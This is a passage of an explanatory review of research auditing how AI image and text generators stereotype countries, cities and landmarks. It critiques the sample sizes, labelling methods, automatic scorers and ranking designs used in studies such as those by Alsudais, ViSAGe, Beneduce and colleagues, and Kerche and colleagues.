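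The journalists tested street scenes by naming each country's capital instead of the country. Images of Jakarta often had skyscrapers, images of Beijing nearly always had red paper lanterns, and images of New Delhi commonly had smog and rubbish. These results are for individual cities rather than whole countries, and capitals differ. Nigeria's capital is Abuja, which planners laid out from the late 1970s, so the test did not cover Lagos.

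Translating a request can change the picture in much the same way as naming a country. *SoS* (2026) compares pictures that generators made from requests in different languages. Finnish requests frequently produced snowy forests, and more than 16% of the descriptions of pictures from Hindi requests mentioned a sari, even with the generator least prone to this. An auditor who asks about Finland in Finnish and about India in Hindi can't tell how much of the difference comes from the country's name and how much from the language. Using English throughout avoids this problem, but it only tests what English speakers get.

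### How many pictures a claim needs

Suppose an auditor sends the same request 20 times and gets traditional dress in 14 of the pictures. The observed rate is 70%, but another 20 pictures would probably give a different count. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

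Here *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of pictures, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Twenty pictures are therefore too few to tell whether the generator shows traditional dress about half the time or more than four-fifths of the time.

Alsudais has only ten pictures for each nationality. If seven of the ten show traditional dress, the confidence interval is 40% to 89%. If none do, it still reaches 28%, roughly the average for the whole test. Each picture is also the only one for its combination of activity and generator, so nobody can tell whether an odd picture reflects a tendency of the generator or chance.

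Ranking the countries would make things worse. If all 206 nationalities had the same underlying rate of 28.4%, with ten pictures each, one or two would still be likely to reach seven or more stereotyped pictures by chance, and about seven would have none. A list of the most and least stereotyped countries would then reflect only chance.

Grouping the countries by region solves much of this problem. The Middle East and North Africa has around 20 countries and so around 200 pictures, which gives its 70.4% rate a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. South Asia has six to eight countries, depending on the definition, and its margin is 10 to 12 points. It is therefore uncertain which region has the higher rate, but both are far above the overall average. The 5.4-point difference between the two generators is also probably real, because each produced 1,030 pictures.

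Rest of World, by contrast, has enough pictures to support a claim about Mexico. Hats appeared in 99 of 100 pictures, which implies an underlying rate of at least about 95%. But the test covers only one generator and six countries. If the true rate is near 70%, an auditor needs about 80 pictures of a country for a margin of error of ten percentage points and about 320 for a margin of five. At 320 pictures each, testing 206 countries would take almost 66,000 pictures for one request to one generator, so it makes sense to screen all the countries with a few pictures each and then examine the ones of interest more closely.

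### Deciding what counts as a stereotype

Before counting sombreros in images, someone has to decide that sombreros matter. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid leaving that decision to the auditor. It started from SeeGULL, an existing catalogue that pairs nationalities with attributes people associate with them, such as Mexicans with sombreros and Germans with being practical. Many of SeeGULL's 1,994 different attributes can't appear in a picture, so three people rated each one on whether an image could depict it. *ViSAGe* kept only the 385 that all three agreed an image could depict. "Sombrero" passed and so did "poor", which a viewer can infer from visible cues, but "kind" did not.

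They then generated 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities with the 2022 generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each picture, labellers marked which attributes on a list they could see. Half the attributes were stereotypes of that nationality, and the other half were chosen at random from other attributes a picture could show. Including the random half is a good idea because it shows how often labellers mark attributes that aren't stereotypes of the nationality. On average, the stereotypes were three times as likely to appear as the random attributes.

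The ratios for single countries are much less reliable. The ratio for Nigerians was 27, but a few more or fewer ticks for random attributes could change it severalfold. For Swedes, Danes, Togolese and Zimbabweans, the labellers never chose a random attribute, so calculating a ratio would mean dividing by zero.

The catalogue is also uneven. It lists 63 attributes that a picture can show for Australians, but only one for each of about 30 nationalities, including Omanis, Canadians and the Swiss. A generator could draw every Omani identically and match at most one entry. *SoS* uses the same catalogue and has the same problem. Pictures that the generator FLUX made from Chinese requests contained 61.9% of the listed visual stereotypes of Chinese people. Those from Finnish requests contained none of the listed Finnish ones, although they showed a lot of snow, which evidently wasn't on the list.

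### Who does the labelling

All of the ViSAGe labellers lived in the United States, though they identified with different nationalities. Their location matters little for labelling a sombrero but more for labelling someone "poor", as they did in about half of the pictures of Bangladeshis. Somebody from Dhaka might have looked at the same shirt and wall and seen an ordinary person at home.

Recruiting raters from the country shown helps, but they don't always agree. When Malakouti and colleagues asked pairs of raters how well a picture showed an activity in their own country, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.58, so a single resident's score is also a noisy measure.

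Automatic labelling is cheaper but introduces other errors. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), an audit in English and Korean, compared an AI model's answers with people's answers to the same multiple-choice questions about pictures from four commercial generators. The model matched the human answer about 67% to 73% of the time, depending on the generator. At that level of accuracy, an automatic count could easily miss a difference as small as the one Alsudais found between DALL-E 3 and Gemini.

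Errors are worse when they consistently favor the same kind of picture. Many audits rely on scorers, models that rate how well a picture fits a piece of text. Malakouti and colleagues tested several on "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. CLIPScore, one of the most widely used scorers, gave a higher score to a picture with real elephants in it. Across the study, its scores barely correlated with human ratings, and such scorers tended to rate exaggerated pictures higher.

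Alsudais found the same weakness in scenes with no cultural content. When the text named the country, the scorers gave higher marks to pictures with traditional dress. A scorer that learned from mostly the same captions as the generator probably rates a picture of a Nigerian in a T-shirt as a poorer match for text that names Nigeria. An audit that used such a scorer to measure accuracy would reward generators for defaulting to traditional dress, the problem it was meant to detect. Developers also use such scorers to filter training pictures, so the same preference could remove pictures of Nigerians in T-shirts before training begins, though Alsudais did not test that.

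Prompt revision is probably the source of some of the traditional dress. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in the revised prompts behind 50.3% of the pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. Those figures imply that requests which gained the word led to traditional dress a little over half the time, and the rest led to it about one time in five. The word is fairly closely associated with the dress, but the image model often adds the dress without it. This association doesn't prove that the word causes the dress, but Urman and colleagues tested the cause directly and found that revision introduced words such as "desert" and "thobe", the long robe, into requests about Saudi Arabia.

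### Asking for the opposite

A generator that shows a stereotype by default does less harm if users can easily ask for something else. Jha and colleagues tested whether they can by comparing three sets of pictures for each nationality, made from a plain request, a request that added a stereotype and a request that added some other attribute. Using embeddings, they found that the plain pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones than to the others for 121 of the 135 nationalities. The pictures for "a Bangladeshi person", "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person" all looked much alike. For the Swiss, "rich" and "poor" gave clearly different pictures.

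Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, found a similar resistance to such requests in Qwen-Image, which dates from 2025, even though newer generators follow instructions far better than that older one. They wrote three versions of each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one requesting the stereotype and one requesting its opposite. In the scenes where all three pictures from the neutral version showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time and produced the stereotype 31% of the time.

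Dai and colleagues also sent the neutral requests to GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, which OpenAI and Google released in 2026. The pictures averaged 3.49 and 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped they were, about the same as those from the two older generators in the test. GPT Image 2 scored highest of the four, although its pictures matched the requests almost perfectly. The researchers had kept only scenes that brought out a stereotype in Qwen-Image, so these averages don't describe ordinary use. They do show that the newer systems produce many of the same stereotypes, and that following instructions well doesn't make a default less stereotyped.

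The test provides little information about countries, though. Only 35 of its 1,831 scenes concern nationality, and the AI judges could rarely tell which of the two nationalities a neutral picture showed. They answered "neither" for 86% or 93% of these pictures. Dai and colleagues therefore warn that a low score on nationality doesn't mean the model avoids the stereotype.

It is hard to tell someone's nationality from a picture. A Nigerian in jeans at a desk looks like many people from other countries. A labeller can name the country only when the picture contains a recognisable sign of it, and most of those signs are stereotypes. It is safer to put the country in the request, as Alsudais did, and have the labeller report only what the person is wearing.

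### Rich countries have other costumes

Image generators caricature richer countries as well as poorer ones. In the Rest of World pictures, all 100 images of "an American person" contained a US flag, as did 84 of the 100 plates of American food. American houses were gothic timber buildings that looked haunted. Urman and colleagues found that revised prompts for Finland were full of snow, pine and birch, even when the request was about advertising or politics.

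The fullest study of a rich country is Leaver and Srdarov's *Generative Imaginaries of Australia* (2025). In May 2024, they entered 55 very short prompts into Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney, using the default settings. They kept the first image or images returned for each prompt, about 700 in total. The pictures were full of red dirt, wild animals and Uluru, the sandstone rock in the central desert, though most Australians live in cities near the coast.

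*‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov's article about their own research, describes how image generators showed Australian families. "An Australian mother" was typically a white, blonde woman holding a baby in a tidy living room. The exception was Firefly, which showed only Asian women. None of the women were Indigenous unless the prompt asked for that. The fathers were all white and mostly outdoors, and one carried an iguana, which isn't native to Australia. Most Australians have European ancestry, so a mostly white set of parents would be accurate, but an all-white set of fathers is not.

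Prompts that specified Aboriginal Australians produced a second, harsher default. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red earth with a fire pit in front, although most Aboriginal people live in cities and towns. The other tools made a similar distinction. In August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leaver and Srdarov repeated both requests in ChatGPT. It produced a realistic picture of a brick family home and a cartoonish picture of a hut in the outback, with dot painting in the sky.

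One picture of each shows that the pattern could still occur, but not how often it did. For the larger set, Leaver and Srdarov interpreted the images themselves and did not try the same prompts for other countries, so their work can't show whether Australia fares better or worse than, say, Kenya. Their images do include stereotypes that a count of traditional clothing would miss. Neither the blonde mother in the beige cardigan nor the man with the iguana is in traditional dress, so both would count in Australia's favour. Some of the gap that Alsudais found between rich and poor countries may therefore come from measuring clothes, since stereotypes of rich countries more often involve flags, animals and scenery.

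## Testing how towns, landmarks and heritage are shown

A generator may draw a convincing small town when a request names one, but show a big-city avenue when the request names only the country. An audit that used only named towns would miss this fault, and it would test requests that few users will ever make. Testing how a generator depicts a country therefore requires requests at more than one scale, such as the whole country and individual towns.

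### "USA" compared with its states and capitals

Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, tested how two openly published generators from 2024, FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, show the United States at three scales. They requested "a photorealistic high-resolution street-view photo" of each state, each state capital and "USA". Each generator made 150 pictures per request, or 15,150 pictures across the 101 requests.

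The researchers computed an embedding for every picture with DINOv2, a model that learned from pictures without captions. They then measured how far apart two places were with the Fréchet distance, which compares two whole sets of pictures:

$$d=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average embedding of a set, and *Σ* is a matrix that describes how the embeddings vary around that average. The first part of the formula compares the two sets' averages, and the second compares their variation. The distance is zero when both match.

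When the request named a state, the pictures followed real geography fairly closely. FLUX's pictures of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one group, and its pictures of Alaska, Colorado, Montana and other mountainous states formed another. The "USA" pictures had little of this variety and mostly showed dense city streets. Distances from "USA" ranged from 331.8 for New Jersey to 2,594.5 for Hawaii in FLUX, and from 413.7 for Illinois to 3,352.9 for Arizona in Stable Diffusion. In both models, the farthest state scored about eight times as high as the nearest, but because the formula squares distances, it was not quite three times as far away.

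Beneduce and colleagues conclude that images of "USA" show a metropolitan stereotype that leaves out rural areas, small cities, deserts and the tropics. Their sample pictures support this, but their full rankings fit it less well. The table shows where some places rank among the 50 states or the 50 capitals, with 1 being the closest to "USA".

| Place | Description | Rank with FLUX | Rank with Stable Diffusion |
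|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | State that includes Chicago | 3 | 1 |
| Mississippi | Mostly rural state | 13 | 22 |
| Vermont | Mostly rural state | 38 | 34 |
| California | One of the most urban states | 46 | 33 |
| Nevada | One of the most urban states | 44 | 47 |
| Jackson | Capital with about 150,000 people | 3 | 8 |
| Boston | Capital and major city | 6 | 3 |
| Phoenix | Most populous state capital | 39 | 33 |
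| Juneau | Capital with about 30,000 people | 41 | 46 |

Landscape seems to explain the order better than city size, which would put Phoenix near the top and Jackson well below it. Many of the places far from "USA" have deserts, palm trees or high mountains, while most of the near ones are green and fairly flat. The default may resemble a city street in the eastern half of the country more than a metropolis.

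The evidence about rural areas is indirect, because no request specified a village or a farm road. Only four states have mostly rural populations. Three of them, Maine, Vermont and West Virginia, ranked between 32nd and 39th with both generators, but the fourth, Mississippi, was much closer.

It is also unclear how close each state's pictures should be to the "USA" pictures. If 150 pictures of "USA" matched the population, about 18 would show California, 10 Florida and probably none Alaska, so Alaska's distance is compatible with a default that follows population. The distances of California and Florida are harder to justify, since nearly a fifth of Americans live there. A fair mixture would also vary more than the pictures of any single state, so it shouldn't be very close to any of them. A more direct test of lost variety would compare the spread of the "USA" pictures with the spread of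 all the states' pictures pooled. A second batch of "USA" pictures would show how much distance arises by chance.

The models drew some small state capitals wrong even when asked for them by name. FLUX gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture and got Dover wrong, while Stable Diffusion gave Olympia buildings that looked ancient Greek. Beneduce and colleagues suggest that these places have too few pictures in the training data or ambiguous names. The names probably matter a lot, because the requests left out the state. Dover is also an English port, Olympia is an ancient Greek sanctuary, and Frankfort and Montpelier differ by one letter from cities in Germany and France. Juneau has fewer people than Dover or Olympia but no famous namesake, and the researchers found its sample pictures plausible. Repeating the test with "Dover, Delaware" would show how much of the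 problem comes from the name.

### The wrong object

An image generator can misrepresent landmarks and heritage in three ways. It may draw the wrong object, put the right object in the wrong place, or reduce a living town to a correctly drawn monument. A single score for cultural accuracy combines these faults, although each needs a different test and probably a different remedy.

Image generators often draw the wrong object when a request names something little known outside its country. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 buildings, dishes, garments, artworks, celebrations and famous people from 64 countries. One was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. A request for "banku" produced a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Adding that banku is a type of dumpling produced a generic dumpling that didn't look Ghanaian to people who know the dish. Pabellón criollo, a Venezuelan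 dish, came out as a building, presumably because "pabellón" also means "pavilion".

For each item, three people of the relevant nationality rated pictures from three generators released before 2025. They scored how likely each picture was to show the named item on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.25 for FLUX.1 dev and 2.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Public votes on picture quality imply that people would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. Most of the improvement between those two was evidently in how pictures look rather than in whether they show the right thing.

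Rare names in the training data are a likely cause. Rege and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. For food, the count had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings of that generator's pictures, so dishes named more often generally got better ratings. For architecture, the correlation was only 0.10. Captions may still matter for buildings, since many of the buildings' names hardly appeared at all, which left little variation to measure.

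Generators did not always depict poor countries less accurately than rich ones. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested how three generators depicted landmarks, clothing and food from ten countries. The researchers listed 50 items of each kind per country and collected real photographs of them through Bing. Three people from each country then compared the generated pictures with the photographs. With all three generators, Ethiopia ranked fifth for the overall likeness of its landmarks, ahead of Spain and China, but ninth or tenth for clothing. South Korea was among the top three for landmarks and the bottom three for food.

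These rankings come from very few raters, and Bayramli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the countries they classed as overrepresented and underrepresented. But the contrast between South Korea's landmarks and its food recurred with every generator, which is a good reason not to summarise a country with one score. Rege and colleagues also found a small gap between the Global North and South for the items they tested, at most 0.24 points on the five-point scale. North America stood out more, with its items averaging 3.29 for FLUX on how likely a person was to find what the picture showed in that country. The other continents averaged between 2.62 and 2.84, with Europe slightly below Africa.

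The question about finding the item in the country doesn't reliably detect pictures of the wrong thing. When asked for a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, the generator drew mountains and fjords with no costume. One Norwegian gave the picture 1 out of 5 because it showed the wrong thing. Another agreed that it wasn't a costume but gave it 5 because the scenery belonged to Norway. Both answers are reasonable, so an auditor who wants to detect wrong objects should ask people what the picture shows before telling them what it was meant to show.

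Comparing generated pictures with real photographs by computer isn't yet a good substitute for asking people. When Bayramli and colleagues checked automatic measures against their raters' judgements of likeness, the Fréchet distance had a correlation of only −0.11, where −1 would be perfect. A measure they trained on the human ratings reached 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. They compared individual pictures, whereas Beneduce and colleagues compared large sets, so the result doesn't overturn the American rankings. But it does mean that close embeddings aren't enough to show that two places look alike to residents.

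### The right object in the wrong place

A picture can show a realistic street that belongs somewhere else, such as the European-looking streets generated for Pierre, South Dakota. Seo and colleagues found similar mistakes when they tested openly published generators on six countries. Some pictures set East African-style safari scenes in Nigeria, and others mixed Chinese and Japanese styles. Kenya's tourist scenery is wrong for Nigeria, even though Nigeria has game reserves where an elephant could appear.

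Parts of a picture can also look as if they belong somewhere else. In the test by Rege and colleagues, one Chinese rater thought the main tower in a picture of Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge looked European and gave the picture 1 out of 5. Another thought the bridge, traffic and skyscrapers were typical of modern China and gave it 5. Separate questions about the bridge and its surroundings would have made that disagreement easier to interpret. It would also be useful to hide the country's name and ask people from several countries whether the scene could be near their home. This would reveal, for example, a picture of "Nigeria" that Kenyans recognise and Nigerians don't.

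Users who notice such a mistake may try to correct it by editing the picture. Seo and colleagues tested this with five editing models. They told each model to change a picture to represent a subject in a given country, such as a modern house in Korea, and repeated the instruction for five rounds. People from that country rated the original and the results after rounds one, three and five. There were 17 raters, two from India and three from each of the other countries.

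Human ratings fell sharply, but CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its text, rose by an average of 0.7%. An auditor who relied on CLIPScore would have concluded that the editing was harmless or slightly helpful. Averaged over the five models, the human score fell by about 55% for Nigeria, 54% for the United States and 17% for Kenya. The accompanying text gives India's fall as 49.5%, but the individual figures average only about 20%.

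The steep fall for the United States suggests that much of the damage was not specifically cultural. The human score averaged ratings for image quality and cultural representation, so a blurred or distorted picture would lose points even if its house still looked Korean. Kenya's score may have fallen less partly because its raters gave the original pictures only roughly 3 out of 5, while raters in Nigeria and the United States gave most of theirs about 4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost only about 3%, probably because it changed the pictures least.

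A separate experiment by Seo and colleagues provides better evidence of a cultural fault. They told two image-editing models to transform pictures into the "style" of another country. The models often changed the colours or added a national symbol but left the buildings, signs and clothes mostly unchanged. Someone who tries to move a generated street from Ohio to Lagos this way may get the same street with a Nigerian flag. Pictures edited towards the United States still looked like photographs, while those edited towards other countries commonly became drawings or paintings. The word "style" may have encouraged the drawings and paintings, but the instruction for the United States used it too.

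### A correct monument for a whole town

A generator can draw the Eiffel Tower accurately and still misrepresent Paris by putting it in almost every picture of the city. Tests of named landmarks can't detect this. Bayramli and colleagues took their landmarks from Wikipedia, heritage websites and travel platforms, so a generator could match every photograph of them and still show no ordinary street in any of the ten countries.

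Tourism researchers have applied the concept of destination stereotypes to generated images. They used the generator DeepAI to make ten pictures each of Paris, London, Barcelona, Rome, Bangkok, Beijing, Tokyo, Sydney, New York and Istanbul. Google's image-recognition service then listed what it detected in each picture, and the language-processing method Doc2Vec turned each list into 20 numbers. For every city, the cosine similarity between pictures was above 0.99. The researchers concluded that the pictures were highly homogenised and reinforced stereotypes.

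The conclusion may be right, but the 0.99 is poor evidence for it. The most frequent labels for Paris were "building" and "sky", followed by words such as "vehicle", "urban" and "window", which would suit pictures of almost any city. Neither "tower" nor "river" was among the top ten. Only seven of the ten Paris pictures had the label "building", and only five had "window", yet every pair scored above 0.99. A measure that rates such different lists as nearly identical would probably give a high score to almost any two city scenes. Doc2Vec usually needs far more text than a hundred short lists of labels to learn useful distinctions.

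The researchers also compared pictures only within each city. If a picture of Paris and a picture of Beijing also score 0.99 when compared, the score doesn't measure anything specific to Paris. Nor did they compare the generated pictures with real photographs, and ten real photographs of central Paris would also be full of buildings and sky. The sample pictures are more persuasive than the statistic, showing the Eiffel Tower for Paris, red buses for London, the Forbidden City for Beijing and the Opera House for Sydney. But there are only two samples per city, and even if all ten pictures of Paris had contained the tower, the Wilson interval for the underlying rate would run from about 72% to 100%.

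A sound version would count specific things, such as whether a famous landmark is visible and whether the scene is a residential street. It would use at least 80 pictures per city and several wordings of the request, and it would include cities that aren't major tourist destinations. It would then measure similarity between generated pictures of the same city, between generated pictures of different cities, and between real photographs of the same city. If generated pictures of Paris had an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, compared with 0.5 for real photographs, the generator would have lost much of the city's variety. If its pictures of Paris were also 0.8 similar to its pictures of Rome, it would be showing a generic city rather than a Parisian stereotype.

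Some recent studies of street scenes use parts of this design. *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models* (2026) measures the share of each picture taken up by trees, sky, buildings and roads. Shares are more informative than labels because a narrow lane and a wide boulevard both contain "building" and "sky", but in very different proportions. The generated scenes kept the differences between cities on this measure. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) works at a much finer scale, testing six generators on 112 individual city blocks. It compares requests at three levels of detail and includes controls from the same city, which can help show whether a picture suits the block or only the city around it. It also reports averages that give each city equal weight, so a city with many blocks can't dominate the result.

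The choice of real photographs matters as much as the calculation. Pictures from a search engine or a holiday-photo site would overrepresent monuments, so a generator that copied this bias would appear accurate. Photographs taken at random points along a city's roads would be better, but they would miss places that cars can't reach, such as the parts of Makoko, in Lagos, where people travel by canoe.

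## Testing how text generators describe and rank places

Text generators have defaults for named places, just as image generators do, because even a paragraph leaves out most of a city. A paragraph about Lagos can cover more than a picture of one street, including the port, the film industry, the traffic, the churches and the differences between districts, but it still has to be selective. These defaults can also affect pictures through captions and prompt revision. Zhao and colleagues found a leaning even in neutral descriptions of street scenes. Researchers look for such leanings by asking a model to describe a place freely, recommend where to go, or choose between two places.

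### Describing a city

In January 2025, Rida Qadri and colleagues published a study that tested how models describe cities in open-ended answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. For each of 50 cities around the world, they wrote five versions of the request and kept ten answers to each, which gave 2,500 descriptions. Three paid annotators marked which themes each description contained, such as culture, economy, history or government, and the majority decided. Culture was prominent in descriptions of European and North American cities, and economy was prominent in those of African cities.

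Coding for themes is coarse. A description gets the same mark for culture whether it contains half a sentence about food or three paragraphs about novelists. It can also mention both culture and economy, so a high score for one doesn't lower the other. Fifty descriptions are enough to show how a model treats one city, but the regional comparison rests on only 50 cities, and collecting more descriptions of the same cities wouldn't make it more reliable.

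Qadri and colleagues called the pattern erasure by simplification. Whether theme counts can establish that depends on how erasure is defined. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition with six components. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with ordinary language.) Under this definition, an output erases a target if it de-emphasizes that target compared with an alternative output that does less to repeat an undesirable pattern. The output must also be one that ought to reflect certain knowledge. The table applies this definition to the city descriptions.

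| Component | Meaning | In the city descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears | The complexity of a culture |
| Object of analysis | Where researchers look for it | The generated descriptions |
| Background conditions | The pattern an output should not repeat | Western media showing the Global North as the home of culture and the South as a place for economic development |
| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | Probably knowledge of the world's cultures |
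| Alternative | A better output | Not stated |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | Fewer descriptions that mention culture |

The background conditions are the strongest part of the case. Liu and colleagues single out Qadri's team for describing them in detail. These conditions resemble those Said described in *Orientalism*, and they explain why a shortage of culture in descriptions of African cities is worse than a shortage of, say, geology.

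The missing alternative is a bigger problem than it looks, because the same 2,500 descriptions could pass by one standard and fail by another. Liu and colleagues infer that Qadri's team would prefer descriptions with equal amounts of culture for every country, but that would be a strange aim for individual cities. A fair description of Frankfurt or Houston probably dwells on banks or oil, and one of Lagos may well begin with its port and markets. Another possible standard is the mix of themes in what residents write about their own city, which could contain more economics than the models produced, or far less. The counts show that the models treated regions differently, in a familiar direction, but not how far any description was from a good one. They also can't show simplification directly, since a description of Paris that listed only museums would score perfectly for culture and still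 be one-dimensional.

Other researchers set an exact standard for a model's output without justifying it. In a 2023 study that Liu and colleagues also examine, Schwöbel and colleagues measured how likely a model was to complete phrases such as "I live in" with each country's name, and compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the model should match that population rather than, for example, its own users. They also discuss a news article about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob foreign tourists. An automatic summary dropped every nationality in the story, but Liu and colleagues don't call this erasure because they could not identify an unjust pattern that the omission repeated.

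### Recommending somewhere to go

Qadri and colleagues also collected 280 travel recommendations for people interested in culture. None of the recommended cities was in West, East or Central Africa. London was the only city recommended in Northern Europe, which includes Britain in the United Nations' scheme. The researchers called this erasure by omission.

A count of cities is easier to interpret than a count of themes, because nobody has to judge whether a city's name is present. None of the 280 answers named a city in those three African regions. About one person in seven lives there, so a list that followed population would have included about 40 of their cities, and a list that followed tourist arrivals would have included only a handful. If the answers were independent, the Wilson interval would put the underlying rate below about 1.4%. They probably weren't fully independent, since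 similar requests to the same model tend to produce similar answers.

London is a harder case because it may be the best single answer for every traveller who wants a city with good museums and theatres. A model that always recommends it would then serve each of them well but never send anyone to Dublin, Copenhagen or Riga. The fault exists only across the whole set of answers, as in most of the research on erasure that Liu and colleagues reviewed. Someone setting a default has to decide whether the model should recommend the best city each time or pick at random from several good ones.

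*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports a much larger test, on restaurants instead of cities. The researchers sent nearly a million requests to five language models, covering 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities. They wrote the requests for 320 invented users who differed in income, age, sex and whether they lived in the city or were visiting. The models made up some restaurants, mostly in neighbourhoods with weaker digital and physical footprints. They made up almost none when the researchers gave them a list of real restaurants to choose from.

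Even when given the list, the models still never recommended 41.5% of the restaurants, and none of the five recommended nearly a fifth of them. The 41.5% is presumably an average for a single model, since otherwise the two figures would be the same. If the models' omissions were unrelated, all five would miss the same restaurant only about 1.2% of the time (0.415⁵). The models evidently tend to omit the same restaurants, so a user who asks a second chatbot for a wider choice may not get one.

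Recommendations are also meant to leave places out, and some of the omitted restaurants may be bad. When Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if many people followed the advice, money moved from chains and fast food to independent restaurants with table service, a change many residents would welcome. Deciding whether 41.5% is too many would require the same figure for a good local critic or for a site that ranks restaurants by customer ratings.

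The recommendations also depended on the user. From the same set of restaurants, the models recommended more expensive ones to tourists than to residents, though the tourists' restaurants also had a more socially mixed clientele. Users with higher incomes got more expensive and less popular restaurants. A model can therefore have different defaults for visitors and residents of the same city, and an auditor who sends every request without a user profile will miss the difference.

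### Forcing a choice between two places

Descriptions and recommendations vary so much that they are hard to compare across hundreds of places. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, avoided this problem by asking questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and telling the model to reply with only a name, adding "You have to pick one." Between March and May 2025, they put 20.3 million such questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The paper's title adapts the "male gaze" of film theory, and refers to a view of places shaped by the training data, designers and owners of AI systems.

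They wrote 311 comparisons, from fairly measurable ones, such as which country has the fastest-growing technology sector, to "Where are people more beautiful?" and which country has "smellier people". For each comparison, they asked about every pair of countries twice, once in each order. With 197 countries, that makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. The number for each of the other sets of places is calculated the same way.

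| Places | Number | Questions per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 197 | 38,612 |
| US cities | 91 | 8,190 |
| UK cities | 79 | 6,162 |
| US states | 50 | 2,450 |
| Brazilian states | 27 | 702 |
| New York neighbourhoods | 73 | 5,256 |
| London neighbourhoods | 51 | 2,550 |
| Rio de Janeiro neighbourhoods | 38 | 1,406 |
| Total | | 65,328 |

Multiplying the total by 311 comparisons gives the 20.3 million.

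Asking about each pair in both orders matters because, in early trials, the model always chose the first country for some questions. A country gains a point if the model picks it both times and loses a point if the model picks it neither time. If the model picks Germany once and Brazil once, the pair is a tie and neither score changes. Scores can range from −196 to 196. A score near zero could mean that a country won about as often as it lost or that nearly all its pairs ended in ties.

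Kerche and colleagues found that every model they tested made inconsistent choices, sometimes choosing A over B and B over C but not A over C. If the choices had been consistent, a computer could have sorted 197 items with about 1,300 comparisons, without asking about every pair. The rankings therefore summarise the results of pairwise comparisons, and there may be no single ordering of countries behind them.

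The model did give the same answer to a repeated question 97% of the time. That sounds like a firm view, but the researchers had also set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to 0.1. If the model would pick Germany with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* it picks Germany with probability

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

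At a temperature of 0.1, a model that leans 60% toward one answer would give that answer 98% of the time, and two answers to the same question would agree about 97% of the time. So if the repeats used the same setting, the 97% agreement could come from leanings as slight as 60 to 40. An ordinary user at a higher temperature would see such a leaning as a mixture of answers. The rankings record which way the model leans on each pair, but not how strongly.

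Some leanings are also justified. Brazil's murder rate is many times Germany's, so a model that rates Germany as safer isn't necessarily repeating a prejudice. Kerche and colleagues advise against reading their rankings as correct or incorrect. That is sensible for rankings of "better vibes", but it would be useful to know how far the safety rankings depart from crime figures.

The neighbourhood results are harder to excuse. When asked where people were more beautiful, the model tended to choose areas of London, New York and Rio with more white or affluent residents. Kerche and colleagues report that the pattern also held for questions about who was uglier, more ignorant or smellier. These unflattering questions are a useful control, because a model that picked the more famous name would rank the same neighbourhoods highest on both kinds of question.

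### Five explanations for the rankings

Kerche and colleagues group their findings into five biases. One of them, availability bias, arises because developers can more easily collect text that is in English or about rich countries. France, for example, ranked first for better bread, while sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low. The researchers suggest that breads such as kisra, a Sudanese flatbread, get little coverage in English.

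Pattern bias depends on which words appear together in the training text, regardless of how much text there is. If "smart" appears near Finland or Singapore more often than near Chad, the model will tend to choose Finland or Singapore without using any education data. Chad ranked last for "smarter", and Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries in the top half.

Averaging bias occurs when a model condenses many differing sources into one simple summary that keeps the most familiar association. Kerche and colleagues use this to explain why Iran ranked first for poetry traditions. Western coverage of Iran is mostly about sanctions and politics, but the country is also strongly associated with poetry because Rumi and Hafez are famous.

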